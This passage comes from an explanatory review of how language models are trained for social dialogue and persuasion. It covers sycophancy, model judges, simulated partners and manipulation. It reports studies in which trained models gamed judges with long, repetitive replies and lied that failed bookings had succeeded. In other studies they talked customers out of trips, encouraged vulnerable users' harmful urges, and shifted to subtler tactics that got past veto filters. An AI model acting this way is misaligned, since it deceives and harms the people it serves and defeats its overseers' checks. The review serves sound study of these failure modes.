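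Commercial models differ in the same way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% and 78% of the time, respectively. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. A test that measured only resistance to users would make Opus 5 look much better. Part of the conflict may also come from how researchers measure it, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the conflict depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers.

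### Teaching a model whom to believe

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, argue that the usual pairs leave out the information that should settle the matter, namely how reliable the other speaker is. In their experiments, a model first chooses between two answers from a set of clues. A source then asserts the opposite answer and states how often it is right. If the model's confidence in its answer is $p$ and the source is right with probability $r$, the odds that the original answer is correct become

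$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

These odds fall below 1 when $r$ is greater than $p$, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than its own judgement. If the source is right 75% of the time, a model that is 70% sure is left with odds of 0.78 and should switch, while one that is 80% sure is left with odds of 1.33 and should keep its answer.

Yang and Yeung first trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary preference pairs, which teach a model to resist bare insistence and accept reasoned testimony, and varied the weight on acceptance. At one extreme, the model never followed a reliable source and rejected a source no better than a coin toss 85% of the time. At the other, it followed the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the worthless one. Without this training, the model followed the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the worthless one 52% of the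 time, a better combination than any trained version achieved.

They then built pairs in which the preferred answer depended on whether $r$ was greater than $p$. After DPO on these pairs, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. Training it only to imitate the preferred answers gave 50%. IPO, the variant of DPO used in the study of written arguments, did as well as DPO, so the gain seems to come from the comparisons and their labels rather than from one particular loss.

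However, the trained model trusts what a source says about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. A persuader could exploit this by claiming an excellent record.

### When there is no answer key

All these experiments have an answer key, so the label on a pair doesn't depend on a judge's preference. Researchers can count wrongly abandoned answers and wrongly rejected corrections separately, which is how they discovered that resistance training made models reject too many valid corrections. But the key covers only the conclusion, not the argument for it. One DuET-PD message for the correct psychology answer quotes a "Dr. Jane Smith", who appears to be invented, and the Holistic pairs reward the model for accepting such a message because the answer is right.

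Most social tasks have no answer key. If Amara agrees to go camping after three rounds of persuasion, nobody can look up whether she should have. Nor can they look up whether someone should accept an apology, give to a charity or change their mind on most political issues. Without a correct answer, researchers can't sort conversations into those that push towards the truth and those that push away from it, so they can't build a balanced set as Tan and colleagues did. They also can't easily recognise over-correction. When cloning seemed to make a social agent easier to persuade, researchers couldn't tell from its lower goal score whether it had given in too soon or accepted fair proposals.

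The label then has to come from a judge or a user, who may simply like being agreed with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that the 11 models it studied affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. It also found that preference datasets reward this kind of validation.

In some social tasks, researchers can check part of a model's behavior against a fixed standard. They can describe one quarrel from both sides and mark a model down for telling each person that they alone are right, without deciding who is right. In the chair sale, they can use arithmetic to mark a buyer down for going above their limit, or for not lowering it on learning of an equally good chair for less, but arithmetic can't determine the right price between the two sides' limits. Researchers could also label the buyer's reply to the story about a rival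 if the simulation specified in advance whether the rival exists and hid this from the buyer.

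## How far can model judges and simulated partners be trusted?

Most of the evidence on social agents depends on a model judge to score the conversation and a simulated partner to take part in it, both in place of people. In SDPO, GPT-4o fills both roles in training and testing, and it also picks the faulty turn and the segment to train on.

Suppose GPT-4o overrates speakers who keep repeating "I completely understand how you feel." A replay in which Isabelle does this gets the best score of the five, GPT-4o credits that part of the conversation for the success, and training makes the phrase more common. The test score then rises too, because GPT-4o awards that score as well. This procedure wouldn't show whether a real person in Amara's position found the phrase irritating.

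The hand check of 40 pairs by Ma and colleagues covered two of GPT-4o's tasks, with these average results:

| GPT-4o's task | Correct | Ambiguous | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty turn | 27.3 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Choosing the segment | 25.0 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

Clear mistakes are therefore rare, at about one in twenty, but the tasks make it easy for a choice to count as correct. The prompt for finding the faulty turn specifies a fairly critical reply that could be better, and most conversations contain several. The prompt for choosing the segment states which conversation is better, so GPT-4o only has to explain a verdict it already gave as scorer. The 40 pairs also come from the final dataset, which excludes sessions that no replay improved.

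The review didn't cover the scores, which decide the winner of each pair. Ma and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that GPT-4o's ratings for goals and relationships are close to people's. But that kind of evidence comes from ordinary conversations. Training favors whatever raises the score, so it can produce conversations on which the judge and people disagree more. To check for this, researchers have to collect new human ratings after training, as SOTOPIA-RL did on a small scale.

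### How SOTOPIA-RL gives each turn its credit

SOTOPIA-RL uses a judge for credit assignment as well as for scoring. Yu and colleagues train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in five steps.

1. Two copies of GPT-4o hold conversations in 100 SOTOPIA scenarios, and GPT-4o scores each speaker at the end.
2. GPT-4o goes through each finished conversation again and rates how much each of the speaker's turns mattered to a given score: 0 for no effect, 1 or 2 for a moderate effect, 3 for a large one.
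3. The turn's reward is the final score multiplied by this rating, which is first scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that turn, without what came afterwards.
5. The agent learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and then improves by online reinforcement learning. For the same point in a conversation it writes 16 possible replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely.

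The reward for turn $t$ on one dimension is

$$r_t = G \times A_t$$

where $G$ is the final score and $A_t$ is the scaled rating. Yu and colleagues calculate it for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, rescale each so that it runs from 0 to 1, and take the average. Their formula doesn't make clear whether they rescale within each conversation or over the whole dataset. It has to be the whole dataset for the final score to matter. Within a single conversation, $G$ multiplies every turn's reward equally, so it would cancel out, and a disastrous conversation would earn the same rewards as a successful one.

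Suppose the buyer of the antique chair gets it for $80 in four turns, and the judge gives the buyer 9 for the goal, 3 for the relationship and 6 for knowledge. Suppose also that rewards in the dataset range from 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge and from 0 to 5 for the relationship. Each cell shows GPT-4o's rating followed by the rescaled reward.

| Buyer's turn | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average reward |
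|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliments the chair | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0.40 | 0 → 0 | 0.13 |
| 2. Asks about its age and the wobbly leg | 1 → 0.30 | 1 → 0.20 | 3 → 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 3. Offers $80 because of the leg | 3 → 0.90 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.30 |
| 4. Says thank you and arranges collection | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.20 | 0 → 0 | 0.07 |

If only the goal counted, the offer's reward would be three times the question's, but with all three scores the question's reward is slightly higher.

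The method can reward harmful turns when a conversation goes badly, because GPT-4o is instructed to rate how critical a turn was, not how good it was. If the buyer had opened with an insulting $20 and the seller had ended the talk, the judge might give a goal score of 2. The insult could then get a rating of 3 for being critical and a reward of 2, while a harmless greeting gets 0. Yu and colleagues add a rule for the goal dimension that lowers the rating of turns that drew a neutral or negative response. Even then, the insult can't get less than the greeting, because the goal reward can't be negative.

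### What the choice of credit changes

Yu and colleagues compared four ways of turning a final goal score into rewards for individual turns. The table shows each applied to the chair sale, which had a final score of 9 and ratings of 0, 1, 3 and 0. The last column gives the resulting agent's goal score on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios, with the cloned model as partner.

| Credit | Rewards for the four turns | Goal score after training |
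|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every turn gets the full score | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| Singular: the most critical turn gets everything | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: the turns share out the score | 0, 2.25, 6.75, 0 | 6.74 |
| Direct: each turn gets its own fraction of the score | 0, 3, 9, 0 | 7.21 |

The cloned model scored 6.76 before any reinforcement learning. Only direct credit improved on that score, and uniform credit made the model much worse. An appendix describes uniform credit differently, as an equal share of the score for each turn. Uniform credit probably fails because the reward depends mostly on the state of the conversation. If the buyer already has a friendly seller and a fair price, almost any next line comes from a conversation that ended well. The reward model then has little basis for distinguishing the 16 candidate replies, and training amplifies its errors.

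A subtler drawback of scaled credit is that it divides a fixed total among the turns, so a good turn receives less credit when other turns are also good. Direct credit can give several turns high credit.

Rating turns in hindsight also made a large difference. In another run, GPT-4o rated each turn from the preceding conversation alone, and Yu and colleagues trained the reward model and the agent on those ratings in the same way. That agent scored 6.69, no better than the cloned model, while the agent trained on ratings of finished conversations scored 7.81. For example, the question about the wobbly leg looks like small talk until the buyer uses the answer to justify $80. The result is good evidence that a judge needs the whole conversation to assign credit, although GPT-4o also gave the scores being compared.

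Judging messages in hindsight can also reward luck. If the seller was desperate to clear the patio, everything the buyer said will seem to have worked. The reward model should partly correct this, since it learns from many conversations and can't predict which seller will be desperate.

People agree fairly well with GPT-4o about which turns mattered. Four annotators rated every turn in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93 and with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77. Weaker models' ratings also correlated with GPT-4o's at above 0.7, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a top model. That is plausible, but models can also agree because they make the same errors.

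### The claim of no reward hacking

Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent's gains don't come from reward hacking, which overlaps with judge-pleasing. They define reward hacking as gains that depend on one partner or one judge, or that don't carry over to interactions with people. They tested dependence on the judge by changing it while keeping the cloned model as partner, and dependence on the partner by changing it while keeping GPT-4o as judge. The table shows the goal score on the hard scenarios before and after reinforcement learning.

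| Model | Used as the judge | Used as the partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 → 7.81 | 5.91 → 7.39 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 → 8.25 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 → 7.35 | 6.54 → 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 → 7.75 | 6.00 → 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 → 8.05 | 6.88 → 7.64 |
| Cloned model | Not tested | 6.76 → 7.75 |

All five judges gave the trained agent a clearly higher score, so it hasn't simply learned GPT-4o's quirks. The gain is less consistent across partners, at 1.48 with GPT-4o but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o as partner, the same agent scored 7.39 here and 7.17 in Yu and colleagues' main comparison, so a gain of 0.17 is within the variation between test runs. With Claude as partner, the agent's average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

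Human ratings are a better test, because five models can have the same bias. Four people from the research team rated 28 conversations per agent without knowing which agent was which, with two raters per conversation.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π (earlier method) | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 | 36 |
| Trained on the goal reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 | 52 |
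| Trained on all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 | 77 |

From SOTOPIA-π to the final agent, the score from GPT-4o rose by 0.97 and the score from human raters by 0.48. Switching from SOTOPIA-π to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. So human raters confirmed the gain from the goal reward but saw little of the improvement that Yu and colleagues credit to combining several rewards.

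This pattern is consistent with judge-pleasing, but 28 conversations are too few to establish it. Yu and colleagues don't report how much the human ratings varied. If their standard deviation was about 2 points, the standard error on a difference between two agents would be roughly 0.5, so a true gain of 0.60 could easily show up as 0.09. The two columns of scores may also cover different conversations, since GPT-4o's figures match its averages over all 140 test conversations. For the positive result, the same uncertainty means that a rise of 0.48 doesn't confirm that people saw an improvement.

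The rising correlation doesn't settle the question either. It means that GPT-4o and the raters increasingly agreed about which conversations had gone better than others. But correlation ignores a constant difference, so a judge that scored every conversation two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The gap between GPT-4o's average score and the raters' average grew from 1.4 points to 1.9.

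The raters in these tests read transcripts of conversations between two models, and nobody talked to the agent directly. Yu and colleagues list conversations with people as future work, so they haven't tested the third part of their definition, which concerns interactions with people.

### What the judges may be rewarding

An obvious concern is that judges may reward length. The final agent used 77 words per turn, up from the cloned model's 37, and conversations grew from 14.4 turns to 19.6, close to SOTOPIA's limit of 20. Yu and colleagues treat these increases as an improvement, because some training methods make agents fall back on short stock replies. But training with a judge that favors length would produce the same increases. SDPO's agents also became wordier, and neither group rules out that this raised their scores.

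GPT-4o gave both the cloned model and the final agent 9.01 for believability, which is supposed to measure natural behaviour. Few people negotiating over a blanket or a chair speak in 77-word paragraphs, so either the added words were unusually well chosen or the judge isn't sensitive to this kind of unnaturalness.

Another result suggests a change in how the agent talks. Yu and colleagues also tried using their reward models only to pick the best of several replies written by the cloned model. With the combined reward model, this raised the goal score from 6.76 to 6.85, while reinforcement learning with the same reward model raised it to 7.81. The larger gain therefore came from replies that the cloned model rarely writes. These replies could use better strategies, be longer, or both.

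The final agent was also worse at keeping secrets. Over all 90 scenarios, it scored −0.61 for secret-keeping, where 0 is perfect, compared with −0.09 for the cloned model and −0.06 for the agent trained on the goal alone. None of the three rewards penalises a leak, and an agent that talks more and is rewarded for warmth has more opportunities to say something private.

A much smaller experiment shows that training on a judge's score can go badly wrong. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict the next line in everyday conversations written by people. In some runs, a model judge compared the prediction with the real line and rewarded it for having the same meaning and omitting no information. In others, the model learned to make the real line more probable.

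The judge's rewards rose steadily during training, but the model got worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave to the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 if it wrote out its reasoning first. Training directly on the real lines raised the average to −1.72. Two people then chose between 100 lines from each model and the real ones. They chose the untrained model's lines in 36.5% of comparisons, those of the model trained on real lines in 47.25%, and those of the models trained on the judge's score in none.

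Gandhi and colleagues report that the models earned rewards by writing long monologues, repeating details, asking unnecessary questions, copying recent lines word for word, and putting several possible replies in brackets so that one might match the real reply. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward for appropriate length, but others appeared. The rubric encouraged some of this, since a longer reply is more likely to contain everything in the real one.

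The judge in this experiment was the same weak 3-billion-parameter model that training started from. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. But even Opus's scores matched human ratings poorly on the qualities that matter most in social dialogue. On 50 conversations, the correlation was above 0.5 for meaning and completeness, but only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style.

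These results show that a rising reward from the judge isn't evidence of improvement by itself. The same caution applies if a model judge vetoes manipulative conversations before training, since an agent can learn what the judge misses. The results don't prove that SOTOPIA's judges are as easy to exploit, because GPT-4o is far stronger and scores an outcome instead of a resemblance.

### How simulated partners differ from people

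Even with a perfect judge, a simulated partner can mislead, because the agent may learn tactics that work on the simulation but not on real people. The crudest simulation uses one model to write both sides. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this with SOTOPIA's usual setup of two separate agents. Bargaining scenes ended in a sale 94% of the time when GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, but 30% of the time with separate agents.

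The script writer has access to both sides' goals, so the characters don't have to discover anything. When two strangers at a party try to find out if they have a friend in common, one of them mentions the friend's name about 13% of the way through the scripted conversation on average, compared with 39% when separate agents play the strangers.

Zhou, Su and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of these scripts and let two copies of it converse as separate agents. The rate of sales rose from 30% to 93%. Goal scores in bargaining also rose, but the researchers attribute this to the agents copying the scripts' agreeable manner. In the party scenes, where an agent has to find out something it hasn't been told, the goal score barely improved.

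SDPO and SOTOPIA-RL avoid this flaw by using separate agents, but separate agents aren't realistic either. In one scene, Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, while Lena wants to rest. In the script, Naomi yawns and Lena notices. The separate agents exchange long, polite speeches in which each says she appreciates the other's honesty and repeats her request. Human raters found the scripts much more natural. The experiment also doesn't show how often real people would have closed the sale, so neither 94% nor 30% is a benchmark for human behaviour.

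To check a simulated partner, researchers have to put people in its place. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 451 people and 165 customer-service tasks about flights and online orders. The people followed written instructions to play customers, and they dealt with the same automated agent that 31 language models had faced as simulated customers.

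The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%.

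Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. GPT-4o, which is often the partner in social-dialogue training, scored 71.2. It was especially poor at imitating how people write, scoring 31.5 compared with 87.4 for people. But it did well on outcomes, as the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its success rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 between groups of people.

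So a simulated partner can talk unlike a person and still give roughly the right result. *SimulatorArena*, an earlier study described in *MirrorBench* (2026), also found that simulated users ranked assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Both tasks, like customer service, have a fairly definite result, and the user wants the assistant to succeed. These studies didn't test partners who don't want this, such as a buyer who hopes to pay less or a friend who dislikes camping.

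Assistant models may be particularly bad at playing reluctant people. Simulated users tend to agree too readily, use a narrower vocabulary than people, and fall out of character in long conversations. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes these faults to the training that makes a model a helpful assistant. If an assistant model plays Amara, she may come round to camping because Isabelle was polite, whereas a real acquaintance might have changed the subject.

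### What a more realistic partner changes

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user affects the trained model. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by online reinforcement learning with the same judges and rubric, changing only the simulated user. Some simulated users were models told to play a user, and another was the same underlying model fine-tuned on messages that real users had typed to chatbots.

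The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one. For the middle column, three other models judged the replies to a fixed set of real requests. The last column comes from 283 people who talked with the assistants.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate, model judges | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real user's opening message | 59.9% | Not reported |
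| The same, with a described personality | 61.3% | Not reported |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant's reward rose during training with the ordinary role-playing model, but the study detected a benefit to people only from training with the fine-tuned simulator. In both cases, the gains were also larger when rated by model judges than by people, much as with GPT-4o's ratings of SOTOPIA-RL. The requests in the two tests differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

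A bigger role-playing model didn't solve the problem. Moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 60.0% to 63.3%, a gain close to the margin of error. A similar increase in the size of the fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the simulated users are. Role-playing models behave predictably, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of situations, while real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

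The gains were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and absent in mathematics and programming. This suggests that the partner matters most when success depends on adjusting to someone, as it does in negotiation and persuasion. But the users in this study wanted help, and the assistant had no private goal that conflicted with theirs, so the effect may not be the same size in those settings.

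The study also weakens the evidence from other researchers' tests with new partners. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with role-playing models. The partners in Yu and colleagues' test and the unfamiliar persuadees that PROBE-RPO persuaded were all assistant models playing a role. Success with them is weak evidence of success with people, and a simulator fitted to human conversation would be a harder test.

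But fine-tuning doesn't make a simulator realistic in every respect. In the customer-service study, a fine-tuned simulator called UserLM, whose method Suh and colleagues followed, scored 62.0 on the index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM had only 8 billion parameters, and playing a customer with detailed instructions may require a different skill from writing typical user messages. The simulator that seems most human on a checklist may therefore not be the best training partner. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training simulated users as a growing line of research, because models merely told to play a user drift from how real users behave.

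### Comparing scores between papers

Goal scores from different papers can't be reliably compared, even if the judge and the partner are the same. SDPO and SOTOPIA-RL both tested the same version of GPT-4o on the 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, with GPT-4o as both judge and partner. It scored 7.90 in one paper and 8.19 in the other.

| Goal score with GPT-4o as partner | Ma and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
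|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all scenarios | 7.90 | 8.19 |
| Their trained agent, all scenarios | 8.13 | 8.31 |
| GPT-4o, hard scenarios | 6.10 | 6.97 |
| Their trained agent, hard scenarios | 6.69 | 7.17 |

On the hard scenarios, the two scores for the same model differ by 0.87, more than the gaps between most of the training methods. Ma and colleagues used five pairs of characters for each of the 90 scenarios, while Yu and colleagues used two. Ma and colleagues also rearranged the prompt so that each turn became a separate message. Either of these differences could have contributed to the gap, as could chance.

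SOTOPIA-RL's raw scores are higher than SDPO's by 0.18 on all scenarios and by 0.48 on the hard ones. But SDPO has the larger lead over the GPT-4o score reported in its own paper. It leads GPT-4o by 0.23 on all scenarios and 0.59 on the hard ones, while SOTOPIA-RL leads by 0.12 and 0.20. Comparing leads over GPT-4o is only a rough correction, since SDPO started from Llama-3.1-8B and SOTOPIA-RL from Qwen2.5-7B.

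Changing the judge has an even larger effect. For the same cloned model and partner, the average goal score was 6.06 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge and 7.19 with Qwen2.5-72B. This 1.13-point difference is larger than the 1.05-point gain from SOTOPIA-RL's training, as scored by GPT-4o. A newer paper that used a more generous judge could therefore report a record score for an agent that is no better.

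## Does the training teach models to manipulate?

Training can teach a model to manipulate people if manipulation earns better feedback than honesty. The clearest demonstration used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from replies labelled good or bad, to train models on conversations of one or two turns with simulated users. A withdrawn ChatGPT update and experiments with human raters suggest that feedback from real people has similar weaknesses. Researchers who trained agents for social goals in SOTOPIA reported no comparable harm, but they mostly didn't measure it.

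### What counts as manipulation

Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant for a flight to New York. The assistant tries to buy the ticket but gets an error that the customer can't see. If it reports the error and gives reasons for trying again tomorrow, it is persuading the customer. If it says the ticket is booked, it is deceiving them. It could also ask whether they really want to go in this weather. If the forecast is terrible, the question needn't involve a lie, but it may lead the customer to drop the trip without learning that the booking failed.

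Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no agreed definition of manipulation, even for manipulation between people. They describe it through four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the speaker wants the listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false. Manipulation can also use true statements, as when someone mentions recent plane crashes to keep another person off a flight. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the speaker's aim or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

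Some of these properties are easier to check during training than others.

| Property | Meaning | Possible check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises the model's reward | Trace whether the reward depends on the person's reaction | Nearly all goal-driven dialogue fits |
| Intent | The model plans how its behaviour will serve an objective | Read its written reasoning, or change the situation and see if it adapts | The written reasoning may not be what produced the reply |
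| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the model is trying to change them | Ask them, or reveal the tactic and ask if they had noticed | People may be mistaken, or agree with whatever the question suggests |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off than they otherwise would have | Compare with a conversation without the influence | Someone has to decide which changes are harmful |
| Deception | The person acquires a belief that the speaker thinks is false | Compare statements with facts fixed in advance | Misleading truths pass |

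An incentive to influence someone isn't enough to identify manipulation. An agent in SOTOPIA scores higher when its partner agrees to go camping, but a program that chooses exercises for a mathematics student also has to change what the student believes.

Counting persuasive techniques doesn't work either. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice. The models weren't told to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 turns contained at least one persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. So did 63.4% of 372 Reddit comments written by people. A filter that removed every conversation with such a technique would remove nearly all the training data, including encouragement for people with depression.

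Deception is the easiest property to check if the scenario sets the relevant facts in advance, as the booking tool's error message does, because a program can compare the assistant's claim with the record. The remark about the weather would pass this test. To catch it, developers could tell the simulated customer about the error afterwards and ask whether they would still have given up the trip.

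### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users' ratings. Companies have a reason to train this way, because ratings from users are free and reflect what customers like. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

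1. The current model talks to simulated users in 160 starting situations per environment.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the probability that the model gives to each number, so a user split evenly between 8 and 9 gives 8.5.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations stand in for a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth for a thumbs down. Every reply in a conversation gets the same label.
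4. KTO trains the model on the labelled replies, and the updated model starts the next round.

The labels are relative, so in every round some conversations count as good, whatever their quality. If the users like indulgence, training reinforces replies that are slightly more indulgent than the rest, and the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent model. This may explain how training reached behaviour that the original model almost never showed.

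The four environments contained 28 types of situation and about 128,000 opening states, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.

| Environment | What the user wants | What wins a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, theft or violence | Encouragement | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, steer the user away from booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
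| Action advice | Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To play down the risks so that more users take the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and advises her on how to hide it.

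The booking results show how labelling a whole conversation can reward a lie. The conversations have two turns, and a customer who believes the ticket is booked is pleased in both. The false claim then gets a thumbs up along with the polite goodbye. The tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have made it easier for the model to discover the tactic of steering the customer away.

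Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Imitating only the best-rated conversations, instead of using KTO, led to similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour to the feedback rather than to a particular model or training method, and they expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse.

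### Picking out the vulnerable users

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into gameable ones, who reward harmful encouragement, and others, who rate it poorly. The model saw a short profile of each user, describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

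A small calculation shows why this pays. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable. Suppose that a harmful reply scores $G$ points more than an honest one with a gameable user and $L$ points less with anyone else. The harmful reply has the higher expected score if

$$qG > (1-q)L, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With $G$ = 4 and $L$ = 3, $q$ has to exceed 43%, so encouraging everyone would lower the average score if only 2% of users were gameable. But suppose some detail appears in the profiles of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%, of users with that detail are gameable. The model scores best by being harmful to everyone with that detail and honest with the rest.

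The detail that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In one experiment, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in listing red instead of blue as their favourite colour. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another experiment, the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could only tell them apart by talking to them. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

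Social dialogue offers many such cues. In SOTOPIA, friends see each other's personalities, and every conversation reveals something about the partner. The training is partly meant to teach models to adapt to a partner, so a test of social skill can't treat adaptation itself as a warning sign.

### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing publicly available safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much.

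They then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general question about harm, a set of written principles and a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of bad behaviour instead of removing them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The veto had removed the false claims from the good examples and left this subtler tactic. A customer who arrives at the airport without a ticket will discover the lie, but one who decides against the trip may never learn about the error.

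The veto model had enough information, since its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding such an error from the user as an example of deception. GPT-4o-mini also produced the counts of how often the trained model steered customers away, so it could apparently recognise the tactic when the question was specific. Developers can ask such a specific question only if they already know what to look for.

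In therapy talk and political questions, the vetoes removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A model judge that screens preference pairs could have the same weakness, because the winning conversation would be the most effective one the judge did not reject.

Standard tests often missed the change as well. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The trained models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of therapy users had been gameable, there was no difference. Models that had also received safety data looked safer on the tests but were still harmful in therapy conversations.

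The tests don't resemble the conversations in which the harm occurs. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests an answer. Yet the harmful behaviour spread beyond the training situations, and a model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings.

Reading the model's reasoning was no more reliable. The researchers let a trained therapy model think privately before replying, which it hadn't been able to do during training. Its notes almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and many showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare, so a filter that looked for stated bad intentions would have let most of these replies through.

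### How far the simulation goes

The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness in users, but Williams and colleagues built in that weakness. They told the simulated users how to rate replies, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for harmful choices in action advice to turn out well. They acknowledge that parts of this setup are unrealistic and don't estimate how often such exploitation would happen in practice. But they argue that some real users prefer validation, rate replies before the consequences arrive, or can't see what a chatbot has done.

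The conversations were also short. Carroll and colleagues expected longer ones to offer more opportunities for manipulation, but when Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harm didn't increase much. They attribute this to a weak training method, a plausible but untested explanation. Most SDPO segments contain only two turns by the trained model, so manipulation did appear at lengths close to those that current multi-turn preference training uses.

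### Competing for an audience

Models can also become less honest when a simulated audience chooses between two messages. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and each picked one.

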